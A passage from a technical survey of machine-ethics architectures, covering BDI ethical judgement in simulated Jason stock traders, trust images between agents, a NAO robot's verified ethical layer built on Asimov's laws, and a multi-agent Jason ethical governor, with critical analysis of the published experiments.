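Moral philosophers distinguish a theory of the good, which evaluates actions or outcomes, from a theory of the right, which determines what someone may or should do. In this design, values and moral rules make up the theory of the good, and ethical principles and their order make up the theory of the right.

The main reason for separating moral rules from ethical principles is that the right action depends on the alternatives. Cointe and colleagues give the example of a starving orphan who steals an apple from a supermarket. Many people would call theft immoral but still accept this one. If the orphan could get the apple honestly, stealing it would no longer be right, although the moral rule against theft is the same in both cases.

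Moral rules can also conflict. In an example that the 2016 paper adapts from the philosopher Benjamin Constant, a fugitive is hiding in someone's house. A killer comes to the door, asks where the fugitive is and threatens to kill the householder for not cooperating. The householder's moral rules are to prevent murder and not to lie, and the possible actions are to tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. Cointe and colleagues apply three principles, from most to least preferred:

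- The action satisfies the doctrine of double effect, which allows some actions with bad side effects if the harm is unintended and the reason is serious enough.
- No moral rule forbids the action.
- The action is possible, and at least one moral rule or desire supports it.

In their evaluation, telling the truth and refusing both satisfy the doctrine of double effect, but lying does not. Refusing is right because it also satisfies the next principle, which telling the truth fails. Oddly, telling the truth passes the doctrine even though it betrays the fugitive. The 2017 version of the example leaves the doctrine out.

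The example depends on using lower principles to break ties, but the judgement rules in the printed ASP program do not do this. They return every action that satisfies the highest principle that any action can satisfy, so the householder would still have to choose between refusing and betraying the fugitive. Cointe and colleagues use the word "dilemma" for such a choice, which a principle cannot settle.

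The design also keeps an agent's desires separate from its morals, so that the agent can explain how it reconciled the two. It leaves out simulated emotions, which some other designs include. Both choices are meant to let people check a decision afterwards by following the agent's reasoning.

However, these principles only accept or reject each action. All routes open to the aircraft without brakes cause some harm, so if its moral rules classed every such harm as immoral, it would have no right action under `perfAct`, `dutNR` or `desNR`. The designer would have to add a principle that compares bad options. The traders in the 2017 article have an "Aristotelian" principle for choosing the lesser evil, adapted from work by Jean-Gabriel Ganascia.

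### Jason traders and a CArtAgO market

Ethical investment is a good test for this design because investors disagree about what is ethical. One fund may refuse to hold shares in arms manufacturers, while another may put more weight on honest trading. In *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier treat such policies as settings that the designer can replace without changing the judgement process.

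Each trader is a Jason agent, and the marketplace uses CArtAgO artifacts. Each stock has an order book that sorts the offers to buy and sell by price and matches them. For example, if one agent offers to sell 13 shares at a price at which another wants to buy 8, 8 are sold and an offer to sell the other 5 stays in the book.

The agents perceive these changes as beliefs. Every minute they also receive statistics on each share, including its average price over the last 20 and the last 40 minutes. They want to buy a share when the 20-minute average is above the 40-minute average, and otherwise to sell. If the price is more than two standard deviations from the 20-minute average, they do the opposite. An agent can make a trade if it has enough money or shares for it.

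The ethical judgement comes between this evaluation and the choice of an intention. Only actions judged right go on to the agent's usual deliberation. This adds whole stages to the reasoning cycle, one of the options described earlier for introducing ethical rules. The stages are written as Jason rules, which derive new beliefs from existing ones.

The agents start with beliefs about the companies. They believe that the French energy company EDF produces nuclear power, and that Legrand, which makes electrical equipment, has an FSC label, a certification for responsible forestry. One value support states that buying shares in a nuclear producer goes against promoting renewable energy:

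```
~valueSupport(buy(Asset,_,_,_), "promote_renewable_energy") :-
    activity(Asset, "nuclear_energy_production").
```

The symbol `~` means that the agent believes the statement to be false. A similar rule without the `~` states that buying the same shares supports the fight against climate change. Both values are subvalues of "environment", and a moral rule makes it moral to support any of these:

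```
moral_eval(X, V1, moral) :-
    valueSupport(X, V1) & subvalue(V1, "environment").
```

The agent therefore concludes that trading EDF is both moral and immoral. It needs an ethical principle to decide what to do. One of its principles, `desireNR`, is Robin's `desNR` under another name, and the Jason rule for it ends with this condition:

```
not moral_eval(Action, _, immoral)
```

The condition excludes EDF. It also has the weakness of negation described earlier, because the agent treats a company's shares as harmless if nobody has told it that the company runs nuclear plants.

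The traders in the 2016 experiment have the three principles from the Robin Hood table, but with `desireNR` before `dutyNR`, the reverse of Robin's order. When no perfect trade is available, they therefore prefer a profitable trade that breaks no moral rule to a moral trade they do not desire.

### Results for EDF and Legrand

The 2016 simulation had three kinds of trader. Ten random traders per asset placed orders at random prices and volumes, to imitate the noise of a real market. Eight traders without ethics followed only the price strategy. Two ethical traders used the same strategy to decide what was desirable and then applied the judgement process. Each agent began with a random portfolio worth about 500 euros. Cointe and colleagues chose these numbers to create enough trading opportunities while keeping the simulation small enough to run on a laptop.

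They published the portfolio of one ethical trader, which they considered representative. The trader's number of EDF shares never changed. It held Legrand shares for long periods and, at other times, shares that its moral rules did not mention.

The 2017 article reports a larger experiment with 50 random traders, ten traders without ethics and ten ethical traders. It gives these totals over ten runs of 30 minutes, which must be for the ethical traders alone, since the others were free to trade EDF:

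| Company | Bought | Sold |
|---|---|---|
| AB Science | 6,242 | 5,928 |
| Accor | 7,665 | 7,349 |
| EDF | 0 | 0 |
| Legrand | 12,948 | 12,284 |

EDF trades are moral in one respect and immoral in another. None of the principles permits an action that is immoral in any respect, so these trades are never acceptable, even though the designer may have meant the two values to compete.

Legrand accounts for nearly half of the trades because only its shares are moral to trade, so only trades in them can satisfy `perfectAct`. Cointe and colleagues say the agents traded the other shares for profit when no more ethical investment was possible.

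The judgement rule printed in the 2017 article suggests another reason. Under that rule, a preferred principle overrides a lower one only if some action satisfies the preferred principle and fails the lower one. But every trade that satisfies `perfectAct` also satisfies `desireNR`, so `perfectAct` can never override it. So an agent using this rule could judge an Accor trade right even when a Legrand trade was available. The 2016 ASP program does not have the extra condition.

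It is also hard to tell how much of the preference for Legrand comes from ethics, because the article does not give matching totals for the traders without ethics. Those traders may also have traded Legrand more than the other shares because of how its price moved.

### Shares that the agent cannot sell

The agents receive their first portfolios at random, so an ethical trader may start with shares in EDF, a nuclear power producer. An investor who objects to nuclear power would presumably want to sell them, but the ban on trading EDF also covers selling, so the agent must keep the shares for as long as it manages the portfolio.

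The value support shown above mentions only buying. But Cointe and colleagues describe it as applying to trading in general, and the agents sold no EDF shares in any of the ten later runs, so the full program must count selling as immoral too. To let the agent sell, the designer could remove that objection and add a rule that makes selling such shares good:

```
valueSupport(sell(Asset,_,_,_), "promote_renewable_energy") :-
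    activity(Asset, "nuclear_energy_production").
```

Selling EDF would then satisfy `dutyNR` even when the price strategy gave no reason to sell, provided that it gave no reason against selling.

The Legrand rules have the opposite fault. They make it moral to sell shares in a certified company as well as to buy them, and the ethical traders sold almost as many as they bought. An investor who wanted to support such companies would probably want to keep the shares. In both cases the agents followed their rules correctly, but the rules applied the same verdict to two actions with different effects on the portfolio.

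### What the simulation left unmeasured

Cointe and colleagues say they could not yet answer how much the ethics would reduce the financial performance of a state-of-the-art trading strategy, or how a population of ethical agents would affect a market. Their simulation could have given a first estimate of the reduction under its own conditions, because the ethical and non-ethical traders had the same strategy and began with portfolios of about the same value. The published results do not compare the final values of these portfolios. Random traders drove the prices, so the comparison would have been weak evidence about a real market.

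The simulation shows that the agents' settings influence their trades, but no one tested whether the rules capture what ethical investors want. Unlike the Ethan team, the designers did not use a model checker to prove that an agent always takes an action its principles allow. The model also has no degrees of desire or rightness, so an agent cannot accept a small moral fault for a large benefit. The 2017 article lists uncertain consequences as future work, so an agent cannot yet treat a probable harm differently from a certain one.

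### Judging another agent

An agent can use the same process to judge another agent's action. It works out which actions would have been right in that situation and checks whether the other agent's action is among them. It can also judge separately whether the action was moral. The verdict depends on whose beliefs and rules the judging agent uses.

In a blind judgement, the judge knows only what the other agent did, and uses its own beliefs, desires, moral rules and principles. In a partially informed judgement, it replaces some of these with the other agent's. In a fully informed judgement, it replaces all of them, so the judge can check whether the other agent follows the ethics it has publicly declared.

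In the Robin Hood program, Little John gives money to Peter. Robin believes that Paul is the only poor agent, so he considers giving to Paul the only right action, and his blind judgement is that Little John is unethical. But Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. When Robin repeats the judgement with Little John's beliefs, he finds Little John ethical, which shows that they disagreed about the facts rather than about morals.

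The judge can borrow moral rules instead of beliefs. Cointe and colleagues compare this to judging a physician by the medical code of conduct, which a person can do without being bound by it. If the judge borrows the other agent's principles, it can estimate how that agent would judge it in turn.

The program's rule for a blind judgement is short:

```
blindJudgment(A, ethical, B) :-
    ethicalJudgment(_, A, X, C), done(B, X, C), A != B.
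```

It means that A finds B ethical if B has done some action X to some agent C that would be right for A, and unethical otherwise. This is harsh, because if Little John had simply waited, Robin would also have called him unethical. But it is lenient in that one matching action is enough, whatever else Little John has done.

Cointe and colleagues leave open how the judge learns what another agent believes or values. If the judge asks, the other agent can lie. A thief who knew Robin's rules could claim to have believed that the victim was rich, which would make the more informed judgement less reliable than one made without that information.

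### Trust built on judgements

In later work, agents judge a series of actions instead of one. Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2018), in *Ethics and autonomous agents*, a report from the French research project ETHICAA, describe how an agent turns its judgements into an "image" of another agent. The image starts as a ratio:

```
ratio = total weight of the actions judged to conform
        / total weight of all the actions judged
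```

In the market simulation, every action has the same weight. Whenever two orders match, a trader receives a message, judges the agents involved and updates its images of them. A ratio below 0.4 makes the image "improper", a ratio from 0.4 up to 0.6 makes it "neutral", and anything higher makes it "congruent". When the image reaches a threshold set by the designer, a Jason plan adds the belief that the agent is trustworthy.

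An agent can have several moral images of another agent, each for a different group of rules. It might trust another trader on environmental matters but not on honesty. Its own moral rules can refer to this trust, for instance by defining it as irresponsible to delegate a task to an agent with a bad record. The report also suggests giving access to some patient data only to agents that comply with the medical code. For example, a home-care agent could check another agent's record on privacy before sending it a blood-pressure reading.

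Judging and trusting are actions, so an agent can have moral rules about them too. Giving recent actions more weight makes an agent forgiving. In *Introduction to ethics in artificial agents*, Bonnet (2023) contrasts this with intransigent trust, which an agent gives only to those whose behaviour it judges ethical, and asks whether it is moral to be intransigent towards agents on which human lives depend.

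Boissier and colleagues tested the images on a market with random traders and three groups of ethical traders, each group with its own theory of the good. The judging agent's ratios for traders that shared its ethics stayed close together. The ratios for most other traders slowly settled at levels that depended on their behaviour. The published results do not show agents using trust to choose partners.

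Some random traders dealt only in shares that the judge considered moral or only in shares it considered immoral, and their ratios stayed at 1 or 0. A program that places orders at random can thus get a perfect ethical record if its designer assigns it the right company. Boissier and colleagues note that the model evaluates only behaviour and does not try to work out intentions. This matters for trust because the random trader's record does not show what it would do with other shares.

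The Robin Hood program and the market simulator are available from ETHICAA's *Software* page. *Approche multi-agent combinant raisonnement et apprentissage pour un comportement éthique* later used judging agents' assessments as rewards to train other agents to distribute energy in a simulated smart grid. The learning agents managed to comply with the judges' rules, even when those rules changed during the experiment.

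## An ethical layer that checks a robot's actions in simulation

*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that predicts harms itself, whereas Ethan relies on a planner to label each route with the harms it risks, and the share traders rely on what they have been told about each company. The robot simulates each task before it moves, then compares the results using a short list of logical rules. Its design combines the BDI agents and model checking used for Ethan with the "consequence engines" that Alan Winfield's group in Bristol had been building since 2014.

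### Consequence engines

A consequence engine is a simulator inside a robot's control system that predicts what would follow from each action open to the robot. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, explain the idea with a person who is about to walk into a hole. They score the outcome for the robot and for the person from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with 4 for a low-speed collision:

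| Robot's action | Robot | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If all the actions are equally safe for the person, the robot chooses one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, and bumps into the person before they reach the hole.

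The first tests used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, with one e-puck standing in for the person. The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed, so every half second it could simulate about 30 actions, each for ten seconds into the future. With one "person" to save, the robot succeeded in every run. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%. In some of the failures, it had time to reach one of them but dithered. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, explains that the engine ran continuously, so the robot could change its decision every half second.

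Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, put the simulator in a separate ethical layer and moved to small humanoid robots called NAOs. Their layer combined the person's safety, the robot's safety and the robot's obedience into one desirability score. To prevent needless switching, the layer enforced the best option only if its score was at least 0.2 higher than the next best option's.

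Bremner and colleagues replaced the single score with rules for two reasons. A score is hard to explain afterwards because it does not show which consideration determined the result. It also makes model checking difficult, because arbitrary numbers can make the number of states enormous or infinite.

### One decision from start to finish

Many robot controllers have three levels. The top level sets goals, such as fetching a beer from the fridge. The middle level breaks a goal into tasks, such as walking to the fridge, and the bottom level turns tasks into movements. The ethical layer sits between the middle and bottom levels, so it can replace a task before the robot acts on it.

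In the main test, a second NAO without an ethical layer plays the person. Two objects, A and B, stand on the far side of the arena, and A is dangerous. The person is walking towards A, and the robot's own goal is B. The layer then works as follows:

1. The controller proposes two tasks, walking to A and walking to B.
2. The Simulation Module extends the person's line of travel and takes the object nearest to that line, A, as their destination.
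3. It simulates both tasks, assuming that the person and the robot stop if they come within half a metre of each other. For each task it calculates several distances, including how close the person would come to A.
4. The Ethical Decision Module finds that both tasks would let the person come within 1.5 metres of A. It adds a belief that it needs other tasks, and this belief triggers a rule that calls the Planner Module.
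5. The Planner Module proposes three points on the person's predicted path: the earliest one that the robot can reach in time, and two further along. The Simulation Module simulates these as well.
6. The Ethical Decision Module compares all five tasks. Only the first two interception points keep the person far enough from A. Both bring the robot too close to A, but the first is less dangerous for it, so the module selects that one.
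7. The module adds the belief that this is the current task, and the controller starts the robot walking.

The layer repeats this about once a second. When the robot gets in the way, the person stops. The layer then no longer predicts that the person will reach A, and the robot continues to B. A real person might set off for A again, and the layer would then have to intervene again.

### BDIPython

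The rules in the Ethical Decision Module run in BDIPython, a library that Bremner and colleagues wrote for the project. Robotics programmers commonly use Python, but few know a BDI language. Using one language for decisions and another for control would also make errors more likely.

A BDIPython agent is an ordinary Python object that stores its beliefs and goals in dictionaries. Each rule has a guard function, which tests the beliefs and goals, and a body function, which runs if the guard holds. In each cycle the agent updates its beliefs, removes achieved goals, and runs the first rule whose guard holds. The ethical layer does not use goals, because its decision module compares tasks and does not pursue an outcome of its own.

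BDIPython also lets a guard pick the best of several options, using a comparison function that the programmer supplies. The two rules that choose a task are, in outline:

```
danger_close      and  task x beats every other task, by comparison 4b
                  ->   add belief current_task(x)

not danger_close  and  task x beats every other task, by comparison 4a
                  ->   add belief current_task(x)
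```

The comparison must not form a cycle. If task 1 beat task 2, task 2 beat task 3 and task 3 beat task 1, no task would be best, neither rule would apply, and the layer would choose nothing.

### Asimov's laws as an ordering

The layer needs a code of ethics to apply, and Bremner and colleagues used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two. Bremner and colleagues do not endorse these laws, and point out that they give no way to choose when a robot can save only one of two people. They chose the laws because these are simple, widely known and explicitly about how robots should treat people, and because there is no agreed better code.

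The layer treats the laws as a series of comparisons between two tasks, and moves to the next comparison only after a tie:

```
1.  Prefer the task that keeps the person further from danger.
2.  If tied, prefer the task that gets the robot nearer to where
    a person has ordered it to go.
3.  If tied, prefer the task that keeps the robot further from danger.
4a. If tied, and the person is far from danger, prefer the task that lets
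    the robot wait longer at the interception point.
4b. If tied, and the person is close to danger, prefer the shorter walk.
```

The last two are additions to Asimov's laws. Waiting leaves a margin for error in the predicted paths, and a longer walk gives the robot more chances to fall.

The first comparison covers harm through inaction without a separate rule. Walking to B doesn't directly affect the person, but it ranks below intercepting them because the person ends up nearer to A if the robot walks to B.

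The layer ranks two tasks equally when both are good enough. In most of the experiments, it counted all tasks that kept the person at least 1.5 metres from A as equally safe for them, and below that distance it preferred the task that kept them further away. Setting the thresholds is therefore partly an ethical decision. If a designer raised the threshold for the robot's own safety, for example, the robot would do more to protect itself.

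The direction of each comparison matters even more. The article's formal definition of "preferable" reverses the inequalities, so a programmer who copied it literally would build a robot that prefers to leave the person nearer to danger. The prose and experiments make the intention clear, but the error shows that a robot can use the same predictions to protect someone or to harm them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) warns more generally that building ethical robots necessarily makes it easier to build unethical ones.

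### Asking for better options

Arkin's governor could only veto actions. If such a governor had rejected both of the controller's tasks in the example, the robot would have stood still while the person walked to A. Bremner and colleagues call their layer "proactive" because it can introduce a task that the controller did not propose.

The earlier consequence engines also rescued people, but they relied on the controller to supply the options. The e-puck controller offered every point on a small grid, which would be impractical in most real settings. The first NAO controller proposed the interception points itself. Dennis and Fisher observed that this controller was already using ethical considerations implicitly. They expected a layer that requested its own options to be the first concrete implementation of ethical proactivity. Developers can also test such a layer separately from the controller,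 which contains nothing about rescues.

The Planner Module is the least general part of the design. Its method of using three points on a path suits a person walking towards a fixed hazard, but it cannot generate other actions, such as shouting a warning or moving the hazard. The layer also calls the module only when every task puts the person in danger. If A and B both endangered only the robot, the layer would choose the less dangerous one and not look for a third place to go.

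Bremner and colleagues suggest that machine learning, specifically Bayesian optimisation, could search more widely for good options. But Bayesian optimisation needs a single overall score, and they had removed such a score from the decision module. Some later designs use both numbers and rules. For example, *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) combines a continuous estimate of ethical risk with a symbolic check of compliance for robot arms.

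### The robot experiments

The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres, and four cameras tracked the robots and objects 30 times a second. Bremner and colleagues kept the controllers the same and varied the goals and orders:

| Experiment | Person | Robot's initial goal | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | stands still | A, its own goal | went to B |
| Obedience | stands still | A, by order | went to A |
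| Save human | walks to A | B, its own goal | stopped the person, then went to B |
| Save human and obey | walks to A | A, by order | stopped the person, then went to A |
| Save human with rules 4a and 4b | walks to A | B, its own goal | stopped the person nearer to A, then went to B |

The robot followed the order of the laws in all five experiments. However, the article reports only one trial of each, which it describes as representative of several, and gives neither the number of trials nor a success rate. These trials show that the layer can produce the intended behaviour, but not how often it fails. The e-puck study is more informative about the failure rate because it includes 33 runs of the two-person dilemma.

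In the "save human" trial, the robot mispredicted the travel times and reached the person from the side, but it still stopped them because it kept replanning. With rule 4a, it chose a later interception point, had time to wait there, and met the person directly on their path.

The extra rules do not fully explain this change. For the last experiment, Bremner and colleagues also reduced the danger thresholds from 1.5 metres to 1 metre. With the old thresholds, both useful interception points would have put the robot in danger, so the choice between them would have depended on the third law, and rule 4a would never have applied.

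The robots were also very slow. The person moved at about 2 centimetres a second and the robot at about 4, so the person covered only 2 centimetres between decisions. People usually walk at more than a metre a second. At that speed, someone could cross most of the 1.5-metre safety margin before the layer made its next decision, and the robot would have little chance of overtaking them.

### What the model checker covered

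In earlier work on verification, *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the e-puck consequence engine in Java and placed it in a simulated 5-by-5 grid. Their model predicted very different rescue rates from those in the experiments. In the model, one of the two people never fell into the hole, partly because of where everyone started on the grid. Bremner and colleagues concluded that it is hard to extract an accurate model from ethical code that is mixed in with the rest of a Python program. BDIPython keeps the ethical code separate, so a translator can extract it automatically.

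The translator turns the agent's beliefs and rules into Java data structures for MCAPL, the toolkit that checked Ethan. This requires the programmer to write the rules in a restricted style. For instance, a rule body can contain only a sequence of simple steps, with no loops or "if" statements. The translator does not convert the calculations that compare distances. Instead, the model checker tries every possible result of each calculation: task 1 is better, task 2 is better, or they tie.

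The team verified three properties, one for each law. In words, if the layer has chosen task 1, then:

- task 2 would not have been safer for the person;
- if task 2 would have been more obedient, it would have put the person in more danger;
- if task 2 would have been safer for the robot, it would have been less obedient or put the person in more danger.

The printed formulas for the first and third properties do not match these descriptions, so anyone who reuses them should start from the words.

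With two tasks, the model had 1,192 states and each proof took less than a minute. With three tasks, the team stopped the checker after a week. Many of the cases it explored were impossible, such as task 1 being safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. After the team excluded these circular rankings, the model still had 1,708,076 states and each proof took between 64 and 77 hours. Excluding them also let the team prove that the layer always ends up choosing some task. Without the exclusion, the checker quickly found runs in which no task was best.

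Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three. But the robot in the experiments compared five tasks, three from the planner and two from the controller. The result probably extends to five, since the chosen task has to beat each of the others and every property concerns only one pair of tasks. However, this is an argument by hand, which the checker did not confirm.

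The proofs also depend on the translation from Python to Java. MCAPL checks Gwendolen and Ethan programs directly, but here it checks a Java model of a Python program, and Python has no official formal semantics to compare the model with. The proofs did not cover the simulator, the planner or the thresholds. If the simulator mistook the person's destination, the layer could satisfy all three properties and still let the person walk into danger. Bremner and colleagues say they believe this is the first formally verified ethical robot, and add in a footnote that this was in a simple laboratory scenario.

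### The ethical black box

The layer's fourth module, the ethical black box, records what the layer predicted, which an investigator needs to know to work out why the robot let someone reach A. It is named after aircraft flight recorders. Charisi and colleagues had argued that such a device must store the internal states of a robot's ethical governor as well as the robot's sensor data, so that investigators could find out exactly why the robot made a wrong decision.

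For each decision, the module in Bremner and colleagues' robot stores, with the time:

- the positions of the robots and objects;
- the tasks that the layer considered, and the simulated distances for each;
- the agent's beliefs, the rule that it ran and the results of the comparisons;
- the task that the layer sent to the controller.

In the "save human" trial, an investigator could see from the log that the layer predicted the person would walk to A and that it preferred the first interception point because of the third law. A log from the earlier NAO layer could have shown only that one score was higher than another.

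*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) later proposed a draft open standard for these recorders. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest. One field holds a code for the robot's decision and the reason for it, but this field is optional, so a manufacturer could comply with the draft without recording any decisions. All the sensor fields are optional too. The draft also gives each record a non-cryptographic checksum, which can reveal accidental damage, but someone who altered a record could calculate a new checksum.

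The standard allows the recorder to store camera images and sound from the robot's microphones. In a home, these recordings would help explain an accident but would also preserve private conversations. Charisi and colleagues had left open how such a device should protect privacy, and the ethical layer would be little help with that question.

### Where simulation stops helping

A simulator can predict that two bodies will collide because physical laws determine where they go. Dennis and Fisher doubt that simulation reveals much about privacy within a family, and they consider it ineffective for establishing risks to free will and autonomy. They accept that it might be enough to find privacy risks on social media.

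The NAO robot shows the problem with autonomy. Its model of the person includes the assumption that they do not know which objects are dangerous. Suppose that A is a hot oven and the resident is walking over to switch it off. The simulator predicts the path correctly, and the robot blocks it. If the resident orders the robot to move, the layer disregards the order, because the first law comes before the second. The robot needs to find out what the resident knows and wants, most simply by asking, because a better prediction of the path would not provide that information.

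*Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots* (2024) describes a robot that attributes intentions to people, simulates those intentions and looks for an action that would avert any danger. This could improve the robot's guess about where someone is going, but it does not establish whether the robot is entitled to stop them.

Privacy is even harder to check by simulation. If the home-care agent simulated sending a blood-pressure reading to the resident's nephew, it would learn that the message arrives. Whether this wrongs the resident depends on whether they had already consented, which the agent could look up without a simulation. The layer compares tasks by numerical measures, so it can use such facts only if someone converts them into numbers.

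*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) describes a care robot that gives each action a score for the resident's autonomy. The score is highest when the robot follows the resident's instructions and lowest when it physically restrains them. The scores are based on the designer's judgement of what autonomy requires, so the robot can weigh autonomy against wellbeing without having to simulate autonomy.

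The layer also judges each decision separately. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticises ethical governors and consequence engines for evaluating single actions or short plans, and proposes keeping a running total of how far a robot's behaviour has departed from what is acceptable. A care robot might have a good reason each time it blocked a resident's way, but if it did so twenty times a day, the resident would hardly be free to move around their own home.

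## A governor built from several Jason agents

Dennis and Fisher proposed an arbiter that draws on several evidential reasoners. Two years later, *Ethical Governor Systems viewed as a Multi-Agent Problem* (Cardoso, Ene and colleagues, 2020) presented a first version, built for one application. It had a safety reasoner that simulated physical outcomes and an autonomy reasoner that drew on its own history.

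Cardoso, Ferrando and colleagues turned this into a general framework, which they presented at EMAS, a workshop on engineering multi-agent systems, in 2021 and described in *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI* (2022). Ethan required a modified interpreter, but this framework is ordinary Jason code and leaves the reasoning cycle unchanged. The ethical reasoning takes place in extra agents that exchange messages.

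### How the agents reach a decision

The framework has three kinds of agent. Evidential reasoners propose actions, the arbiter picks one of the proposals, and the execution agent carries it out. At start-up each agent broadcasts its name and role so that the others can write to it. A decision then takes five steps:

1. The execution agent adopts the goal `!act`, whose plan sends every reasoner the goal `suggest_action`.
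2. Each reasoner runs its own `make_choice` plan. This produces an action and a "statement" about it, such as a utility or the word "yes".
3. The reasoner sends its type (for example, safety), the action and the statement to the arbiter, which stores them as a belief.
4. The arbiter counts the replies. Once it has as many replies as there are reasoners, it applies its decision rule and sends the result to the execution agent.
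5. The execution agent runs its plan for that action.

The reusable code contains the messages, the counting and two decision rules. The application developer writes the `make_choice` plans, the plans that execute each action, and the weights or ranks of the reasoners. Each application agent loads the reusable code with Jason's `include` directive, which copies in the beliefs, goals and plans from another file. The application's own code can be very short. For the robot described below, the arbiter's own file has four lines: the `include`, the name of the decision rule and two weights.

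The request in the first step does not mention any action, so the reasoners have to come up with actions themselves. Arkin's governor, by contrast, judged an action it received from the robot's planning software. The execution agent may also evaluate the arbiter's choice and reject it, although the robot always obeys.

The developer decides which actions need ethical reasoning. In her 2021 talk, Dennis calls such systems "constraint-based", as opposed to "global" systems, which treat every decision as an ethical one. However, a plan that acts without adopting `!act` bypasses the governor. A programmer can forget to include this goal as easily as the consent condition in the home-care agent's sharing plans.

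### A robot that warns about radiation

In the first case study, a simulated person walks around a grid, repeatedly visiting a set of goal positions. Some cells are radioactive, at a low (yellow), medium (orange) or high (red) level. A robot tries to keep the person out of these cells. The safety reasoner recommends approaching the person to warn them when they are in danger, while the autonomy reasoner recommends keeping a distance. The robot treats the person as annoyed once it has been in a neighbouring cell for at least four steps in a row.

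Both reasoners attach a utility of 1, 2 or 3 to their proposals. The arbiter multiplies each utility by a weight for that type of reasoner and picks the highest result:

```
score(proposal) = utility(proposal) * multiplier(type of reasoner)
```

Suppose that the person is next to a red cell, and that the robot has been beside them long enough to annoy them. The safety reasoner proposes a warning with utility 3, and the autonomy reasoner proposes moving away, also with utility 3. If the multipliers are 1.2 for safety and 1 for autonomy, the warning wins by 3.6 to 3. The same multipliers give these results in other situations:

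| Nearest danger | Robot | Person | Safety proposes | Autonomy proposes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | beside person | annoyed | warn (3.6) | move away (3) | warn |
| Orange | beside person | annoyed | warn (2.4) | move away (3) | move away |
| Yellow | beside person | not annoyed | warn (1.2) | move away (1) | warn |
| None | beside person | not annoyed | stay (1.2) | move away (2) | move away |
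| Red | at a distance | annoyed | approach (3.6) | stay (3) | approach |

The second row is troubling because the robot leaves without warning a person who is close to medium radiation. If the person had not been annoyed, the robot would have warned them about a yellow cell.

The third row shows that the autonomy reasoner's utilities also depend on safety. When the person is not annoyed, it gives moving away a utility of 2 if they are safe but only 1 if they are in danger. The developer has therefore balanced autonomy against safety both here and in the arbiter's multiplier, and someone who adjusts the multiplier may not notice the balance set here.

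### What changing the weights did

Cardoso and colleagues ran the simulation for 200 steps with each of four pairs of multipliers:

| Safety : autonomy | Warnings | Red steps | Orange steps | Yellow steps | Longest annoyance | Safety chosen | Autonomy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 : 1 | 79 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 4 | 166 | 34 |
| 3 : 1.5 | 77 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 10 | 168 | 32 |
| 1 : 3 | 13 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 3 | 13 | 187 |
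| 1 : 3.5 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 200 |

"Red steps" are steps onto a red cell, and "longest annoyance" is the greatest number of consecutive steps for which the person was annoyed.

The first two settings gave almost the same results, except that the person was annoyed for longer in the second. Cardoso and colleagues explain that the warnings already had high utilities, so a greater weight on safety did not produce more of them. The arithmetic supports this, because only the ratio of the multipliers matters, and raising it from 1.2 to 2 changes the result for only two of the nine possible pairs of utilities. A safety proposal of 2 now beats an autonomy proposal of 3, and a safety proposal of 1 now ties with an autonomy proposal of 2. The first change makes the robot stay to warn an annoyed person about an orange cell, which fits the longer annoyance.

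In the third setting, the autonomy reasoner's lowest possible score and the safety reasoner's highest are both 3, so all 13 of the safety reasoner's wins were ties. The arbiter replaces its current best proposal only if the next one scores higher, so a tie goes to whichever proposal it reads first. All 13 wins led to warnings. In the fourth setting, ties were impossible, the robot gave no warnings, and the person stepped onto red cells three times. The person may therefore have avoided the red cells in the third run only because the arbiter happened to read the safety reasoner's proposals first.

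Cardoso and colleagues intend such experiments to help developers choose weights. These four runs show that changing the weights can have abrupt effects. They cannot show how often a person would be exposed to radiation, because each setting was run only once and the person is simulated by a simple program that avoids radiation when warned, if it can. The results also depend on utilities that the developers assigned by hand.

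### Smoke in a teenager's room

The second case study uses recommendations instead of numbers. A smart home's air-conditioning system detects tobacco smoke in a teenager's room, and the home must choose a response. The scenario comes from Jiminy, a design that uses argumentation to reconcile stakeholders' views.

Each of four reasoners can suggest one action, and attaches "yes", "maybe" or "no" to it. For example, the privacy reasoner suggests warning the teenager. It says "yes" to this on the first occasion, "no" if it has happened before and the parents are at home, and "maybe" otherwise. The arbiter then applies these rules:

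1. If any suggestions have a "yes", send all of those to the execution agent.
2. If none do, send the "maybe" suggestion from the reasoner with the best rank.
3. If every suggestion has a "no", send an empty action.

The developers ranked safety first, then legality, privacy and reliability. In the published run the reasoners replied as follows:

| Reasoner | Rank | Suggested action | Recommendation |
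|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | warn the parents | no |
| Legal | 2 | warn the authorities | no |
| Privacy | 3 | warn the teenager | yes |
| Reliability | 4 | log the activity | maybe |

The house warned the teenager, since that was the only suggestion with a "yes". The ranks played no part.

Two of these recommendations rest on missing information. For this run, the developers gave the reasoners no beliefs about the law, the parents or earlier incidents. Jason's `not` treats missing information as false, so the legal reasoner assumed that smoking by minors was legal and recommended against calling the authorities. The safety reasoner likewise assumed that the parents were out. Both recommendations happen to look sensible here, but the system would make the same ones in a country where smoking by minors is illegal, until someone added that law to its beliefs.

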